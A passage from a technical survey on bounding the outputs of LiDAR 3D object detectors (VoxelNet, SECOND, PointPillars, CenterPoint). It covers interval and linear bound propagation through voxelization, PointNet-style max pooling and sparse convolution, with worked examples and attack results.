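# Bound propagation through voxelization, sparse convolution and non-maximum suppression in LiDAR detectors

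## How LiDAR detectors work and what it means to bound their outputs

LiDAR object detection finds cars, pedestrians and other objects in the measurements of a laser scanner. The scanner sends out pulses of light and times their echoes, and each echo gives one point in space. A detector takes the points from one sweep and returns a list of 3D boxes, each with a class such as "car" and a confidence score. Self-driving cars rely on these boxes to locate other road users.

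Most of these detectors are neural networks, and small, carefully chosen changes to the input can make a neural network give wrong answers. Neural network verification tries to prove that no such change exists within a stated limit. Its main technique, bound propagation, starts from limits on the input and computes limits on the values after each layer, through to the output. This works well for a plain network, but a LiDAR detector also sorts its points into a grid before the network runs and deletes overlapping boxes afterward. Both steps contain yes-or-no decisions that a tiny change in the input can flip.

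### One sweep through the pipeline

*VoxelNet* (Zhou and Tuzel, 2017) set out much of the pipeline that later detectors share. Its input is a point cloud, the roughly 100,000 points of one sweep, each with three coordinates and a reflectance (the strength of the echo). For car detection, VoxelNet keeps the points up to 70.4 m ahead and 40 m to either side, and divides this space into voxels, grid cells 0.2 m long, 0.2 m wide and 0.4 m high. Rounding down gives a point's voxel index, which along the x axis is ⌊(x − x₀)/v⌋, where x₀ is the edge of the grid and v is the length of a voxel. A point 12.37 m ahead therefore has index 61.

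The grid has 352 × 400 × 10 voxels, about 1.4 million, and nearly all of them are empty. *SECOND* (Yan, Mao and Li, 2018) reports 5,000 to 8,000 occupied voxels (those with at least one point) per sweep in KITTI, a public benchmark of driving scenes.

An occupied voxel may hold one point or dozens, but the network needs a feature vector of the same length for each voxel. VoxelNet keeps at most 35 points per voxel, chosen at random if there are more, and appends to each point its offset from the mean of the voxel's points. A small network then passes each point separately through a linear layer, a normalization and a ReLU, the function max(z, 0). Taking the maximum over the points merges their results into one vector. After two rounds of this encoding and a final layer, each occupied voxel has 128 features. The sorting and the encoding make up voxelization.

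The next stage is the backbone, the convolutional layers that combine information from neighbouring voxels. VoxelNet writes its features into the full 3D grid, with zeros in the empty voxels, and runs 3D convolutions over it. These convolutions took 170 of the 225 milliseconds that VoxelNet needed per sweep. SECOND, by Yan and colleagues, replaces them with sparse convolutions, which skip the empty regions. An ordinary sparse convolution produces an output wherever its kernel covers at least one occupied voxel. A submanifold convolution produces an output only where the voxel at that same location is occupied, which stops the occupied region from growing layer by layer. In the paper's timing test, one sparse layer with 64 channels ran about 66 times as fast as the dense version. Once the height axis has shrunk to one or two cells, SECOND converts the result into a dense map seen from above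 and processes it with ordinary 2D convolutions.

*PointPillars* (Lang, Vora and colleagues, 2018) dropped 3D convolution. Its grid cells are pillars, 0.16 by 0.16 m on the ground and as tall as the scene. Each point has nine input features: its coordinates and reflectance, its offsets from the mean of the pillar's points, and its horizontal offsets from the pillar's centre. A linear layer, a ReLU and a maximum over the points produce 64 features per pillar. PointPillars writes these back to the pillars' places on the ground plane, forming something like a 64-channel image, and uses only dense 2D convolution from there. It also caps each sweep at 12,000 pillars and each pillar at 100 points, sampling randomly when there are too many of either and padding with zeros when there are too few.

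To get from the final map to boxes, VoxelNet, SECOND and PointPillars all use anchors, preset boxes at every map location. The car anchor in VoxelNet is 3.9 m long and 1.6 m wide and appears in two orientations, 0 and 90 degrees. For each anchor the network predicts a score and seven offsets. With lₐ and wₐ for the anchor's length and width and dₐ = √(lₐ² + wₐ²) for its diagonal, the predicted centre and length are

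x = xₐ + dₐ·Δx,  l = lₐ·exp(Δl).

An output of Δx = 0.1 therefore moves the box by 42 cm, and Δl = 0.1 stretches it from 3.9 to 4.31 m.

SECOND places about 70,000 anchors in a sweep, and during training four to six of them count as correct for each real object. The detector therefore tends to produce several high-scoring boxes for the same car. Non-maximum suppression (NMS) removes these duplicates. It keeps the highest-scoring box, deletes every lower-scoring box that overlaps it too much, and repeats this with the boxes that remain. NMS measures overlap by intersection over union (IoU), the area or volume two boxes share divided by the area or volume they cover together. PointPillars uses an IoU threshold of 0.5 and ignores the boxes' rotation when computing overlap, because this is much faster than including it and performs about as well.

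Yin, Zhou and Krähenbühl (2020), in *Center-based 3D Object Detection and Tracking*, kept the existing backbones and changed the head. Their detector, CenterPoint, predicts a heatmap for each class and treats each local peak (a cell whose value exceeds that of its eight neighbours) as the centre of an object. It reads the object's size, height above ground, orientation and exact position from the map at that peak. On the Waymo Open Dataset of driving scenes, replacing anchors with centres raised the main accuracy score by 4.3 points with a VoxelNet backbone and 4.5 points with a PointPillars backbone. CenterPoint still uses NMS. Its optional second stage takes the 500 best predictions left after NMS and corrects their boxes using features read at the predicted centre and at four faces of each box.

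| Detector | Grid cells | Convolution | How it proposes boxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| VoxelNet | 3D voxels | dense 3D, then dense 2D | anchors |
| SECOND | 3D voxels | sparse 3D, then dense 2D | anchors |
| PointPillars | pillars | dense 2D | anchors |
| CenterPoint | voxels or pillars | depends on the backbone | heatmap peaks |

### Which changes to the point cloud count

A guarantee needs a perturbation set, the collection of all altered inputs for which it is meant to hold. Zhang, Hou and Yuan (2022), in *A Comprehensive Study of the Robustness for LiDAR-based 3D Object Detectors*, attacked eight detectors by moving points, adding points and removing points. Each attack corresponds to one set. For a point cloud X with points p₁, …, pₙ:

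- **Moving points:** every pᵢ becomes pᵢ + δᵢ, and no shift δᵢ is longer than ε.
- **Adding points:** X gains up to k new points anywhere in the detection range.
- **Removing points:** X loses up to k of its points.

No attacker is necessary for such changes to occur. Scanners make range errors, dark surfaces return weak echoes, and bad weather interferes with both.

The moving set is continuous and, for a cloud of 100,000 points, has 300,000 dimensions. Verification tools usually enclose each point's ball of radius ε in a cube with sides of 2ε, so a proof for the cube also covers the ball. The removing set is finite, but there are about 8 × 10²² ways to remove just five points out of 100,000, which is too many to check individually. Adding points combines both difficulties, because the number of points changes and the new ones can take any position.

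The failure of a strong attack does not prove that a detector is robust. In the experiments of Zhang and colleagues, detectors that use voxels withstood shifted points better than detectors that work on raw points. Some of this difference may come from a weakness in the attack. Many implementations start from the plain mean of a voxel's points, so the attack's gradient is identical for every point in the voxel and shifts them all in the same direction. Other shifts, which this attack cannot produce, may be more effective. Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018) found an example of a missed attack in *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models*. For an image of a handwritten eight, 200 steps of a standard attack, restarted ten times, did not change the classification, but an exhaustive search found a change of the same size that made the model classify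 the image as a two.

### Bounding a network with intervals and with lines

A verifier produces a certificate, a proof that a stated property holds for every input in the perturbation set. For a classifier, the usual property is that the correct class keeps the highest score, which holds if the margin, the correct class's score minus the highest rival score, stays above zero. Computing the smallest possible margin exactly is NP-hard (Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos, 2026, *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*), so practical tools compute a lower bound on it instead. If that bound is positive, the property is proved. For a detector, a natural property is that every altered point cloud still yields a "car" box with an IoU of at least 0.5 with the real car.

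Interval bound propagation is the simplest way to get such limits. It stores a lower limit l and an upper limit u for every value in the network. For an affine layer Wx + b, which includes any convolution, Gowal and colleagues write the interval as a centre μ = (u + l)/2 and a radius r = (u − l)/2. The new centre and radius are

μ′ = Wμ + b,  r′ = |W|r,

where |W| is the matrix W with every entry made positive. A ReLU never decreases as its input grows, so its output interval is simply [max(l, 0), max(u, 0)]. The whole computation costs about as much as running the network twice.

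The weakness is that intervals forget how values depend on one another. Take a network with two inputs x₁ and x₂, each between −1 and 1, and two hidden neurons:

z₁ = x₁ + x₂ + 1,  z₂ = x₁ + x₂ − 1,  y = ReLU(z₁) − ReLU(z₂) + 0.5.

Suppose y is the margin of "car" over "background" and we want to prove y > 0. The affine rule gives z₁ a centre of 1 and a radius of 2, so z₁ lies in [−1, 3]. Similarly, z₂ lies in [−3, 1]. After the ReLUs the intervals are [0, 3] and [0, 1], so the lower bound on y is 0 − 1 + 0.5 = −0.5. The proof fails, although the true minimum of y is 0.5. This bound combines ReLU(z₁) = 0, which requires x₁ + x₂ ≤ −1, with ReLU(z₂) = 1, which requires x₁ + x₂ = 2, and no input satisfies both.

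Linear relaxation keeps track of the dependence. It encloses each ReLU between two straight lines over the input range [l, u]. If l ≥ 0 or u ≤ 0 the ReLU is itself a straight line on that range and nothing is lost. Otherwise the lines are

αz ≤ ReLU(z) ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l),  for any slope α between 0 and 1.

*Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions* (Zhang, Weng et al., 2018) introduced CROWN, which uses such lines to bound each ReLU, and *An Abstract Domain for Certifying Neural Networks* (Singh, Gehr et al., 2019) introduced the closely related DeepPoly. Both methods work backwards from the output. To find a lower limit on y, they replace each ReLU that has a positive coefficient with its lower line and each ReLU that has a negative one with its upper line. They then substitute the previous affine layer and repeat until y has a lower limit that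 is linear in the inputs. The minimum of that linear function over a box is easy to compute.

In the example, write s = x₁ + x₂, which ranges from −2 to 2. ReLU(z₁) has a positive coefficient, so its lower line α(s + 1) takes its place. ReLU(z₂) has a negative coefficient, so its upper line (s + 2)/4 does. This gives

y ≥ α(s + 1) − (s + 2)/4 + 0.5.

DeepPoly chooses between α = 0 and α = 1 by comparing the areas that the lines enclose, and here it picks α = 1. Either choice gives a lower limit of −0.5, no better than with intervals. With α = 1/4, however, the terms in s cancel, leaving y ≥ 0.25, and the proof succeeds. α-CROWN refines the method by using gradient descent to find good slopes. *The Luna Bound Propagator for Formal Analysis of Neural Networks* (LeCates and Wu, 2026) reports that α-CROWN underlies the two best tools in the last two editions of the field's annual competition.

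All these methods are sound, meaning they never verify a property that is false, although most tools use ordinary floating-point arithmetic and so are sound only up to rounding error. They are also incomplete, since a negative lower limit may reflect a real failure or merely loose bounds. Branch-and-bound tightens the bounds by splitting the problem into cases and bounding each one separately. Splitting the example at z₁ = 0 is enough. If z₁ ≤ 0, both ReLUs output zero and y = 0.5. If z₁ ≥ 0, the first ReLU is exact, the range of z₂ shrinks to [−2, 1], and the lower limit is again 0.5, the true minimum. For ReLU networks this kind of search is complete, meaning it can prove or disprove every property given enough time, but the time can grow exponentially with the number of splits.

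α,β-CROWN, which won the 2025 neural network verification competition, combines linear relaxation with branch-and-bound on graphics processors. According to *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025), a tool earned 10 points for a correct answer and lost 150 for a wrong one, which suggests how seriously the field takes soundness.

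### Where the pipeline breaks the rules

The backward substitution above relied on two things. One is a fixed computation graph, in which every input in the perturbation set passes through the same operations with the same connections and weights. If the connections depended on the input, there would be no single matrix W to substitute. Luna, a tool by LeCates and Wu, treats a network as a fixed graph and attaches a bounding rule to each operation. It has rules for affine layers, convolutions, normalization, ReLU, sigmoid, addition, subtraction, and rearranging or selecting entries, but not for sorting or table look-ups.

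Continuity also matters. Over a range from −δ to δ, the two lines bounding a ReLU are never more than δ apart, so shrinking the range makes the bounds as tight as one likes. For a step function that jumps from 0 to 1 at zero, any upper line must be at least 1 there and any lower line at most 0, so a gap of at least 1 remains however small δ becomes. Splitting the range removes this gap only if the split falls exactly on the jump.

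A jump in a function does not by itself prevent verification. PyRAT, which came third in the 2025 competition, lists the rounding-down function among those it supports, and sound bounds for it are easy to state. If the point at 12.37 m can move by 5 cm, its voxel index lies between 61 and 62. But voxelization uses the index as an address, and there is no voxel 61.5. A verifier therefore has to account for the point landing in either voxel, and for how its presence or absence affects both. Adding or removing a point raises a similar problem, since a new point can occupy an empty voxel and removing a point can leave its voxel empty.

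Going through the pipeline with these two conditions in mind gives the following picture.

| Stage | Operation | Fixed graph and continuous? |
|---|---|---|
| Voxel assignment | rounds coordinates and uses them as addresses | no |
| Caps on points and voxels | drop the excess at random | no |
| Voxel features | mean, linear layer, ReLU, maximum | only while each voxel keeps the same points |
| Sparse convolution | sums over occupied neighbours | only while the same voxels stay occupied |
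| Dense convolution | affine layers and ReLU | yes |
| Anchor box decoding | scaling, shifting, exponential | yes |
| Heatmap peaks | compares each cell with its neighbours | no |
| NMS | sorts by score, deletes by overlap | no |

When a cap is exceeded, random sampling can make the same point cloud produce different outputs on two runs. A deterministic certificate therefore requires fixing the random choices or making the buffers large enough never to overflow. Even with a fixed order, an added point can take the last free slot in a voxel and push out a genuine point.

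SECOND differs from PointPillars in using sparse convolution. In both detectors, the features change abruptly when a point moves from one cell to another. PointPillars then passes these features to a dense 2D network with fixed connections, so a verifier that has bounded the features can use standard tools on that network. SECOND instead builds a table for each sweep that lists which occupied inputs feed which outputs. If the set of occupied voxels is uncertain, the table is too, so the verifier has no fixed computation graph through which to propagate bounds.

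The stages that do meet both conditions are still large. The map that enters VoxelNet's 2D layers has 128 × 400 × 352 entries, about 18 million, while the largest of the three networks that Gowal and colleagues trained on small images had only 230,000 hidden units. Training can help, because they found that networks trained with interval bounds adapt until those loose bounds become tight. Such training usually lowers accuracy on unaltered inputs.

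There are four broad approaches to these difficulties. The first is to compute sound bounds for every stage, including voxelization, sparse convolution and NMS, and accept any looseness that results. The second, more modest, is to certify only the stages that standard tools can handle, or to rebuild the others so that they are easier to bound. The third, randomized smoothing, treats the detector as a black box. It runs the detector on many noisy copies of the point cloud and derives a guarantee from the statistics of the outputs, usually with a small stated chance of error. The fourth, masking and splitting, also treats the detector as a black box, but runs it on many parts of the point cloud and combines the results. The parts are chosen so that a few added or missing points can affect only some of the runs.

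## Points that can fall into more than one voxel

Bounding a whole detector starts with the voxel index, ⌊(x − x₀)/v⌋ along the x axis, where x₀ is the start of the grid and v is the cell width. In PointPillars, v is 0.16 m. If x₀ = 0, pillar 1 runs from 0.16 to 0.32 m, centred at 0.24 m, and pillar 2 runs from 0.32 to 0.48 m, centred at 0.40 m.

A point at 0.31 m lies in pillar 1, and its offset from the centre is +0.07 m. If it moves 2 cm to 0.33 m, it falls in pillar 2 and its offset becomes −0.07 m. The offset is one of the network's inputs, so moving the point forward by 2 cm reduces that input by 14 cm.

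Linear relaxation barely constrains the offset across this jump. As a point moves from 0.31 to 0.33 m, its offset rises from 0.07 to 0.08 m, drops to −0.08 m at the boundary, then rises to −0.07 m. Any upper line must be at least 0.08 m at the boundary and any lower line at most −0.08 m, so the gap between them is at least 0.16 m, the full width of a pillar. Every point's offset is already between −0.08 and 0.08 m, so the two lines don't exclude any possible offset at the boundary.

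The same happens to membership, which is 1 if the point is in pillar 2 and 0 if it is not. Suppose the point sits at the boundary and can move by up to ε in either direction. A constant upper line at 1 is sound but useless. A slanted upper line can start at 0 on the far left, but it has to reach 1 at the boundary, so its slope is at least 1/ε and it reaches at least 2 on the far right. This minimum slope grows as the perturbation shrinks.

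### How many points are close to a boundary

A point can change pillar if it lies within ε of an edge. Assume that points are equally likely to be anywhere in a pillar, and that x and y can each move by up to ε. Along x, the strip that is safe from both edges takes up a share 1 − 2ε/v of the pillar, and the same holds along y. A point is safe only if it is in both strips, so the share of points that can change pillar is

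1 − (1 − 2ε/v)².

For 0.16 m pillars, the formula gives about 23% of points at ε = 1 cm, 86% at 5 cm, and all points from 8 cm upward. It also holds if ε limits the straight-line distance, because the shortest way out of a pillar always runs along x or y. For voxels, the height adds a third factor.

| Cell size | Moves up to 1 cm | Up to 2 cm | Up to 5 cm |
|---|---|---|---|
| PointPillars, 16 × 16 cm | 23% | 44% | 86% |
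| VoxelNet, 20 × 20 × 40 cm | 23% | 42% | 81% |
| SECOND with 5 × 5 × 10 cm voxels | 71% | 98% | 100% |

The last row uses the 5 cm voxels of the SECOND model that Zhang and colleagues attacked in their 2022 study. Small voxels preserve more detail, but nearly every point is then close enough to a boundary to fall into more than one voxel.

Assuming uniform placement is reasonable for a whole sweep but can be badly wrong for a single object. If the flat rear of a car runs along a grid line, dozens of its points may lie within millimetres of the same boundary.

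The number of joint assignments is the product of the number of possible pillars for each point. If ε is less than half the pillar width v, a point has two possible columns along x with probability 2ε/v, and two possible rows along y with the same probability. Each point therefore adds 4ε/v binary choices on average, which is 0.25 at 1 cm and 1.25 at 5 cm. A car with 100 points has about 25 such choices at 1 cm, giving 2²⁵ ≈ 34 million joint assignments, and about 125 at 5 cm, giving 2¹²⁵ ≈ 4 × 10³⁷. For a sweep of 100,000 points, the number of joint assignments at 1 cm has more than 7,500 digits.

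### What happens to the features in a pillar

PointPillars describes each point with nine numbers, which change differently when the point moves. The three coordinates change by at most ε, whether or not the point crosses a boundary. Reflectance stays the same if the attacker can only move points.

The two horizontal offsets from the pillar's centre also change by at most ε while the point stays in its pillar. When the point crosses an edge, one of them jumps by 0.16 m minus the distance the point moved.

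The three offsets from the mean of the pillar's points are harder to bound, because they also depend on the other points. If the pillar keeps the same points, the mean is an affine function of their coordinates, and standard tools can handle it. A point's offset from the mean then changes by less than 2ε, and it changes most when the point moves one way and all the others in the pillar move the opposite way. But if a point p leaves a pillar that held N points with mean m, the mean shifts by (m − p)/(N − 1), which changes the features of every remaining point.

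Suppose a pillar holds points at x = 0.20, 0.24 and 0.31 m, with a mean of 0.25 m. If the third point moves to 0.33 m, in the next pillar, the mean of the other two is 0.22 m, so their offsets change by 3 cm although neither has moved. The change can be much larger in height, because a pillar is 4 m tall. If the first two points are on the road at z = −1.7 m and the third is on a van's mirror at z = 0.1 m, the same 2 cm sideways movement lowers the mean height from −1.1 to −1.7 m and changes the height feature of the other two points by 60 cm.

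A verifier can often show that the caps of 12,000 pillars per sweep and 100 points per pillar have no effect. Lang and colleagues count 6,000 to 9,000 occupied pillars in a typical KITTI sweep. Each added point can fill at most one new pillar, so 3,000 added points would still fit under the first cap. For the cap on points per pillar, the verifier can count the points that could reach each pillar. If there are 100 or fewer, no sampling takes place. If there are more, random sampling can discard any of them, so for a certificate to hold for every random draw, the verifier must treat each point in that pillar as possibly missing.

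### Tools that bound the maximum in PointNet

The encoder's last step takes the maximum over a pillar's points. This step comes from PointNet, a network that classifies a single object from its raw points. PointNet sends every point through the same layers, takes the maximum over all points in each channel, and classifies the object from those maxima. The pillar encoder is a small PointNet, so existing methods for verifying PointNet are the natural place to start.

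*Robustness Certification for Point Cloud Models* (Lorenz, Ruoss et al., 2021) presented 3DCertify, the first verifier for such models. It builds on DeepPoly, which bounds y = max(x₁, …, xₙ) from below by the input with the highest lower bound and from above by a constant, the highest of all the upper bounds. This constant ignores how y depends on the inputs, and the resulting loss of precision grows with the number of points. Lorenz and colleagues plotted the gap between upper and lower bounds layer by layer and found that it widened sharply right after the maximum was taken.

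3DCertify replaces the constant with a slanted line. Take x₁ between −1 and 0.25 and x₂ between 0 and 1. DeepPoly's upper bound is y ≤ 1. 3DCertify considers the case in which x₁ is larger and the case in which x₂ is larger, and computes the smallest convex shape that contains both. From that shape it takes the upper bound

y ≤ 0.25 + 0.75·x₂.

At x₂ = 0 the limit on y is now 0.25 instead of 1. The computation needed to find the shape grows exponentially with the number of inputs, so 3DCertify works on groups of up to ten points and then combines the groups' maxima in the same way. It certified 93.5% of the test objects whether the groups had 4, 8 or 12 points, taking 56, 76 and 119 seconds respectively.

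A later method gets the same line without constructing any shape. Xiao, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *Towards General Robustness Verification of MaxPool-based Convolutional Neural Networks*, take the inputs xᵢ and xₖ with the two highest upper limits. Unless xᵢ is always the largest input, in which case y = xᵢ, their bound is

y ≤ uₖ + (uᵢ − uₖ)(xᵢ − lᵢ)/(uᵢ − lᵢ),

where l and u are the lower and upper limits. Plugging in the numbers above gives 0.25 + 0.75·x₂ again. On image classifiers, their tool certified perturbations up to 40% larger than 3DCertify did and ran up to five times as fast.

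Lorenz and colleagues tested 3DCertify on 100 objects from ModelNet40, a collection of 3D models of things such as tables and airplanes. For rotations of up to 3 degrees, the slanted line raised the share of correctly classified objects that were certified from 91.3% to 93.5% with 64 points per object. With 1,024 points, the share rose from 28.1% to 37.1%.

Moving every point independently is closer to the LiDAR problem and much harder. Lorenz and colleagues let each coordinate change by 0.01, roughly 1% of the object's size. 3DCertify could not certify any objects for a normally trained PointNet. After training with interval bounds, it certified 91.4% of the correctly classified objects with 64 points and 84.7% with 256, although accuracy fell from about 86% to between 78% and 79%. A network trained this way on 2,048 points reached 94.9%. Taking a maximum over many points therefore does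 not in itself prevent certification, provided the network is trained for it.

3DCertify leaves out one part of the original PointNet, a small network that predicts a matrix and multiplies the points by it to align the object. Both factors in that product are uncertain, so the product is not linear. Mu, Ruan and colleagues (2022) covered this part in a tool called 3DVerifier. If a and b have lower limits l_a and l_b, then (a − l_a)(b − l_b) cannot be negative, and multiplying out gives a linear lower bound:

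ab ≥ l_b·a + l_a·b − l_a·l_b.

The same trick with (a − l_a)(u_b − b) gives an upper bound. 3DVerifier also reports larger certified perturbations than 3DCertify on networks that both tools can handle. For a nine-layer PointNet and 64 points, it certified an average change of 0.0051 per coordinate, against 0.0036 for 3DCertify. One step of the binary search for the largest certifiable change took 8 seconds with 3DVerifier and 51 with 3DCertify. The strongest attack needed an average change of 0.0201, far more than either tool could certify.

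However, Mu and colleagues print the upper bound for the maximum as y ≤ xₖ, where xₖ is the input with the highest upper limit, and this is wrong if xₖ is the variable itself. In the example above, x₁ = 0.25 and x₂ = 0 give y = 0.25, but the rule would limit y to 0. The bound is sound if xₖ stands for the constant uₖ, but then it is DeepPoly's rule, which 3DCertify had already improved on. Some of 3DVerifier's advantage must come from something other than this bound, since it also does better on networks that use an average instead of a maximum. For networks with a maximum, whether the results are valid certificates depends on whether the code uses xₖ or uₖ.

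Sarker, Ahmad and Dwyer (2023), in *PCV*, first tried to run two general-purpose verifiers, Neurify and Marabou, on PointNet. Both attempts failed because the software that translates networks for these verifiers accepts only 2D convolutions. They instead built PCV, which perturbs the test objects along the gradient, adds random noise and measures accuracy. Accuracy fell to 43.1% at a perturbation of 0.20. PCV is an attack, although it is described as a verifier, and it proves nothing about perturbations it has not tried. They left detectors such as VoxelNet to future work.

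### A bound for one pillar

3DCertify and 3DVerifier assume that the maximum is taken over a fixed list of points, but in a pillar that list is uncertain. The bound below is derived from the encoder's design and is not a published result for LiDAR.

A point's reach is the set of positions it can take. For a given pillar, let M be the set of points that must be in it because their reach lies entirely inside, and let Q be the set of points that may be in it because their reach lies partly inside. Q includes points from neighbouring pillars and from just outside the grid.

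For one channel, let hᵢ be the encoder's output for point i when that point is in the pillar, with lower and upper bounds lᵢ and uᵢ. The coordinates and the offset from the centre are easy to bound, since only the part of the reach inside the pillar counts. Bounding the offset from the mean requires bounds on the mean. The lowest possible mean along an axis is found by placing the points of M at their lowest positions, then adding points from Q, lowest first, as long as each one lowers the mean. The highest mean is found the same way in reverse.

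The pillar's output f in this channel then satisfies

- max over M of lᵢ ≤ f ≤ max over M and Q of uᵢ, if M has at least one point;
- 0 ≤ f ≤ max over Q of uᵢ, if only Q has points;
- f = 0, if neither has any.

The lower limit in the first case holds because a maximum is at least as large as every value it is taken over, and the points of M are always included. The upper limit holds because leaving points out cannot increase a maximum. In the second case the pillar may be empty, and PointPillars writes zeros for empty pillars. Zero is a valid lower limit even if the pillar is occupied, because a ReLU never outputs a negative number.

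The bounds must also account for padding, because the zeros in a pillar's unused rows pass through the same layer as the real points. Unless an implementation masks these rows out, they enter the maximum with the value ReLU(b), where b is the layer's constant term after normalization. The upper limits in the first two cases must then be at least ReLU(b) for the bound to be sound. In the first case, the lower limit also rises to at least ReLU(b) if the pillar cannot be full.

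Verifiers for graph neural networks face a similar problem, because these networks combine values from a node's neighbours and an attacker may add or delete some of the connections. *Exact Verification of Graph Neural Networks with Incremental Constraint Solving* (2025) derives tight bounds for a maximum and a mean when some neighbours are certain, some removable and some addable. In its example, a simple rule gives a lower bound of −3 for the maximum, and accounting for the attacker's limit of one change raises this bound to 2.

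A limit on the number of changes helps in the same way when an attacker removes points from a sweep. If the attacker can remove at most k points, the lower bound for a pillar is the (k + 1)-th largest lᵢ, or zero if the pillar has k points or fewer. There is no such limit for moved points, because all of them can move at once.

The same three points, at 0.20, 0.24 and 0.31 m, show how loose the bound is. Each can move by up to 2 cm along x, and a channel computes ReLU(10·d + 1), where d is the offset from the pillar's centre. This example ignores padding for now. The first two points must be in pillar 1, and their outputs lie in [0.4, 0.8] and [0.8, 1.2]. The third may be in pillar 1, with an output in [1.5, 1.8], or in pillar 2, with an output in [0.2, 0.3].

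| | Pillar 1 | Pillar 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Third point stays | 1.5 to 1.8 | 0 |
| Third point crosses | 0.8 to 1.2 | 0.2 to 0.3 |
| Bound without splitting | 0.8 to 1.8 | 0 to 0.3 |

The bound for pillar 1 is more than twice as wide as the range in either case, and it includes values between 1.2 and 1.5 that cannot occur. The bounds also ignore the dependence between the two pillars. They allow 1.8 in pillar 1 with 0.3 in pillar 2, which would require the third point to be in both pillars, and 0.8 with 0, which would require it to be in neither. With unmasked padding, any occupied pillar here outputs at least ReLU(1) = 1, so pillar 2 jumps from 0 to 1 when the point falls in it.

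The bound gets worse quickly as ε grows. If a pillar contains three uniformly placed points, the chance that all three could leave it is 1.3% when ε is 1 cm and 63% when ε is 5 cm. When all three could leave, the lower bound is zero in every channel, so the verifier cannot distinguish the pillar from an empty one. Sloped linear bounds recover some of the lost precision, but a bound that depends on a point in Q must also hold when the point is outside the pillar, so the verifier has to compute the bound's limits over every position the point can reach.

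Splitting into cases removes the looseness that comes from uncertain membership, but only if the cases stay separate through the whole network. Merging them right after the encoder produces the same interval as in the last row of the table. Lang and colleagues measured 7.7 milliseconds for the backbone and the box predictions, and interval bounds take about twice as long as an ordinary run. At that rate, the 34 million cases for the car with 100 points at 1 cm would take about six days, even if every other point in the sweep stayed fixed. At 5 cm, full enumeration is infeasible.

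A verifier could split on only a few points and use the looser bound for the rest. *Robustness Verification of Graph Neural Networks Via Lightweight Satisfiability Testing* (2025) does something similar for graphs, first settling the uncertain connection expected to affect the most features. For pillars, a good point to split on would be one whose presence changes the maximum in many channels. A point in Q whose upper limits never exceed the lower limits set by M has no direct effect on the maximum, but it can still affect the result by shifting the mean that enters every other point's features.

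### Fewer features made PointPillars sturdier

Attacks seem to exploit the same offsets that complicate these bounds. Zhang and colleagues attacked PointPillars on KITTI by moving each point by at most a fixed distance. Their strongest attack took 40 steps, each in a direction that should increase the detection error, and pulled back any point that went beyond the limit. They measured the fraction of its original mean average precision that the detector kept.

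At 10 cm, PointPillars kept only 7.28% of its accuracy, falling from 67.22% to 4.89%, while SECOND kept 70.80%. To find out why, Zhang and colleagues varied the width of the pillars and then the features. The features made a large difference. Width did not explain the drop, since at 10 cm PointPillars kept less than 8% of its accuracy for every width they tried, from 8 to 20 cm.

| Features of each point | Accuracy kept at 5 cm | At 10 cm |
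|---|---|---|
| Coordinates and intensity only | 83.77% | 64.25% |
| Plus offset from the mean | 49.65% | 25.24% |
| Plus offset from the centre | 36.50% | 11.59% |
| Plus both offsets | 32.86% | 7.28% |

The scale of the inputs is a plausible explanation. Within one pillar, the offset from the centre is the coordinate minus a constant, so it adds no information about how the point moved. But coordinates range over 70 m and the offset over only 16 cm, so the offset needs a large weight to have any influence. The same weight applies to a 5 cm shift, which is almost a third of the offset's range.

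The experiment's percentages compare each version with its own accuracy on unaltered data, so they do not measure how much less accurate the simpler version is on that data. Lang and colleagues found that the offsets from the centre added 0.5 points of mean average precision, which suggests that removing those two features would lower accuracy only slightly. I know of no comparable figure for the offsets from the mean.

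Using only coordinates and intensity would simplify verification, because each point's output would depend only on its own position and would not jump at a boundary. The verifier would no longer need the limits on the mean, and it could safely ignore a point in Q with low outputs. Whether the point takes part in a pillar's maximum would remain uncertain.

The result still concerns an attack, and one that handles voxelization poorly. *Adaptive LiDAR Scanning* (2025), which trains a network to choose where a sensor should scan, calls conventional voxelization "inherently non-differentiable" and substitutes an approximate gradient based on the nearest voxel centre. This problem affected Zhang and colleagues' attack on SECOND. When they sorted the moved points into voxels again, a 7 cm attack slightly improved the detector, to 103% of its original accuracy. The attack worked when they reversed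 the direction of every movement. With 20 cm voxels, only the original direction did damage.

At 10 cm, an attack that moved points to fool PointRCNN, a detector that works on raw points, reduced SECOND to 49.77% of its accuracy, while the attack designed for SECOND itself reduced it to only 70.80%. The direct attack's result therefore overstates SECOND's robustness, and the same could be true for the simplified PointPillars.

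For detectors such as SECOND that describe a voxel by the plain mean of its points, the difficulty lies mainly in changes to which voxels are occupied. The mean always lies inside the voxel, so with 5 cm voxels its horizontal coordinates can vary by at most 5 cm, whichever points enter or leave it. When Zhang and colleagues changed these values but left every point assigned to its original voxel, SECOND kept more than 98% of its accuracy even at 10 cm. Its accuracy fell severely only when the moved points could also fill empty voxels or empty occupied ones.

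## Sparse convolution when the occupied voxels are uncertain

The changes in occupancy that hurt SECOND most are also the hardest to bound in the next stage, because the set of occupied voxels determines which sums sparse convolution computes. A voxel is uncertain if some point clouds in the perturbation set have a point in it and others don't.

### Two convolutions and their masks

Graham and van der Maaten (2017), in *Submanifold Sparse Convolutional Networks*, defined the two operations that SECOND later adopted. Both treat an empty voxel as a vector of zeros. Let mᵤ be 1 if voxel u is occupied and 0 if it is empty, let xᵤ be its features, and let Wₖ be the weight matrix for the neighbour at offset k. The output of a submanifold convolution is

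yᵤ = mᵤ·(b + Σₖ Wₖ·mᵤ₊ₖ·xᵤ₊ₖ),

where b is the bias and the sum runs over the 27 offsets of a 3 × 3 × 3 kernel. An ordinary sparse convolution has the same sum, but in place of the outer mᵤ it has a factor that is 1 if any voxel under the kernel is occupied.

The positions of the points determine which input voxels are occupied, and that occupancy fixes every mask in the network. A voxel still counts as occupied in the next layer even if a ReLU sets all its features to zero. *3D Semantic Segmentation with Submanifold Sparse Convolutional Networks* (Graham, Engelcke and van der Maaten, 2017) describes software that stores the features of the occupied voxels as rows of a matrix. A "rule book" lists the connected input and output rows separately for each offset. Consecutive submanifold layers share one rule book because the occupied voxels stay the same.

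If every mask is known, the masks are constants and the layer is affine in the features, so the interval rule and backward substitution work as usual. A dense convolution gives the same result if the grid holds zeros at the empty voxels and a second mask resets the outputs there to zero. Leaving out the second mask changes the network, because the dense convolution writes the bias into empty voxels and the next layer carries it into occupied ones.

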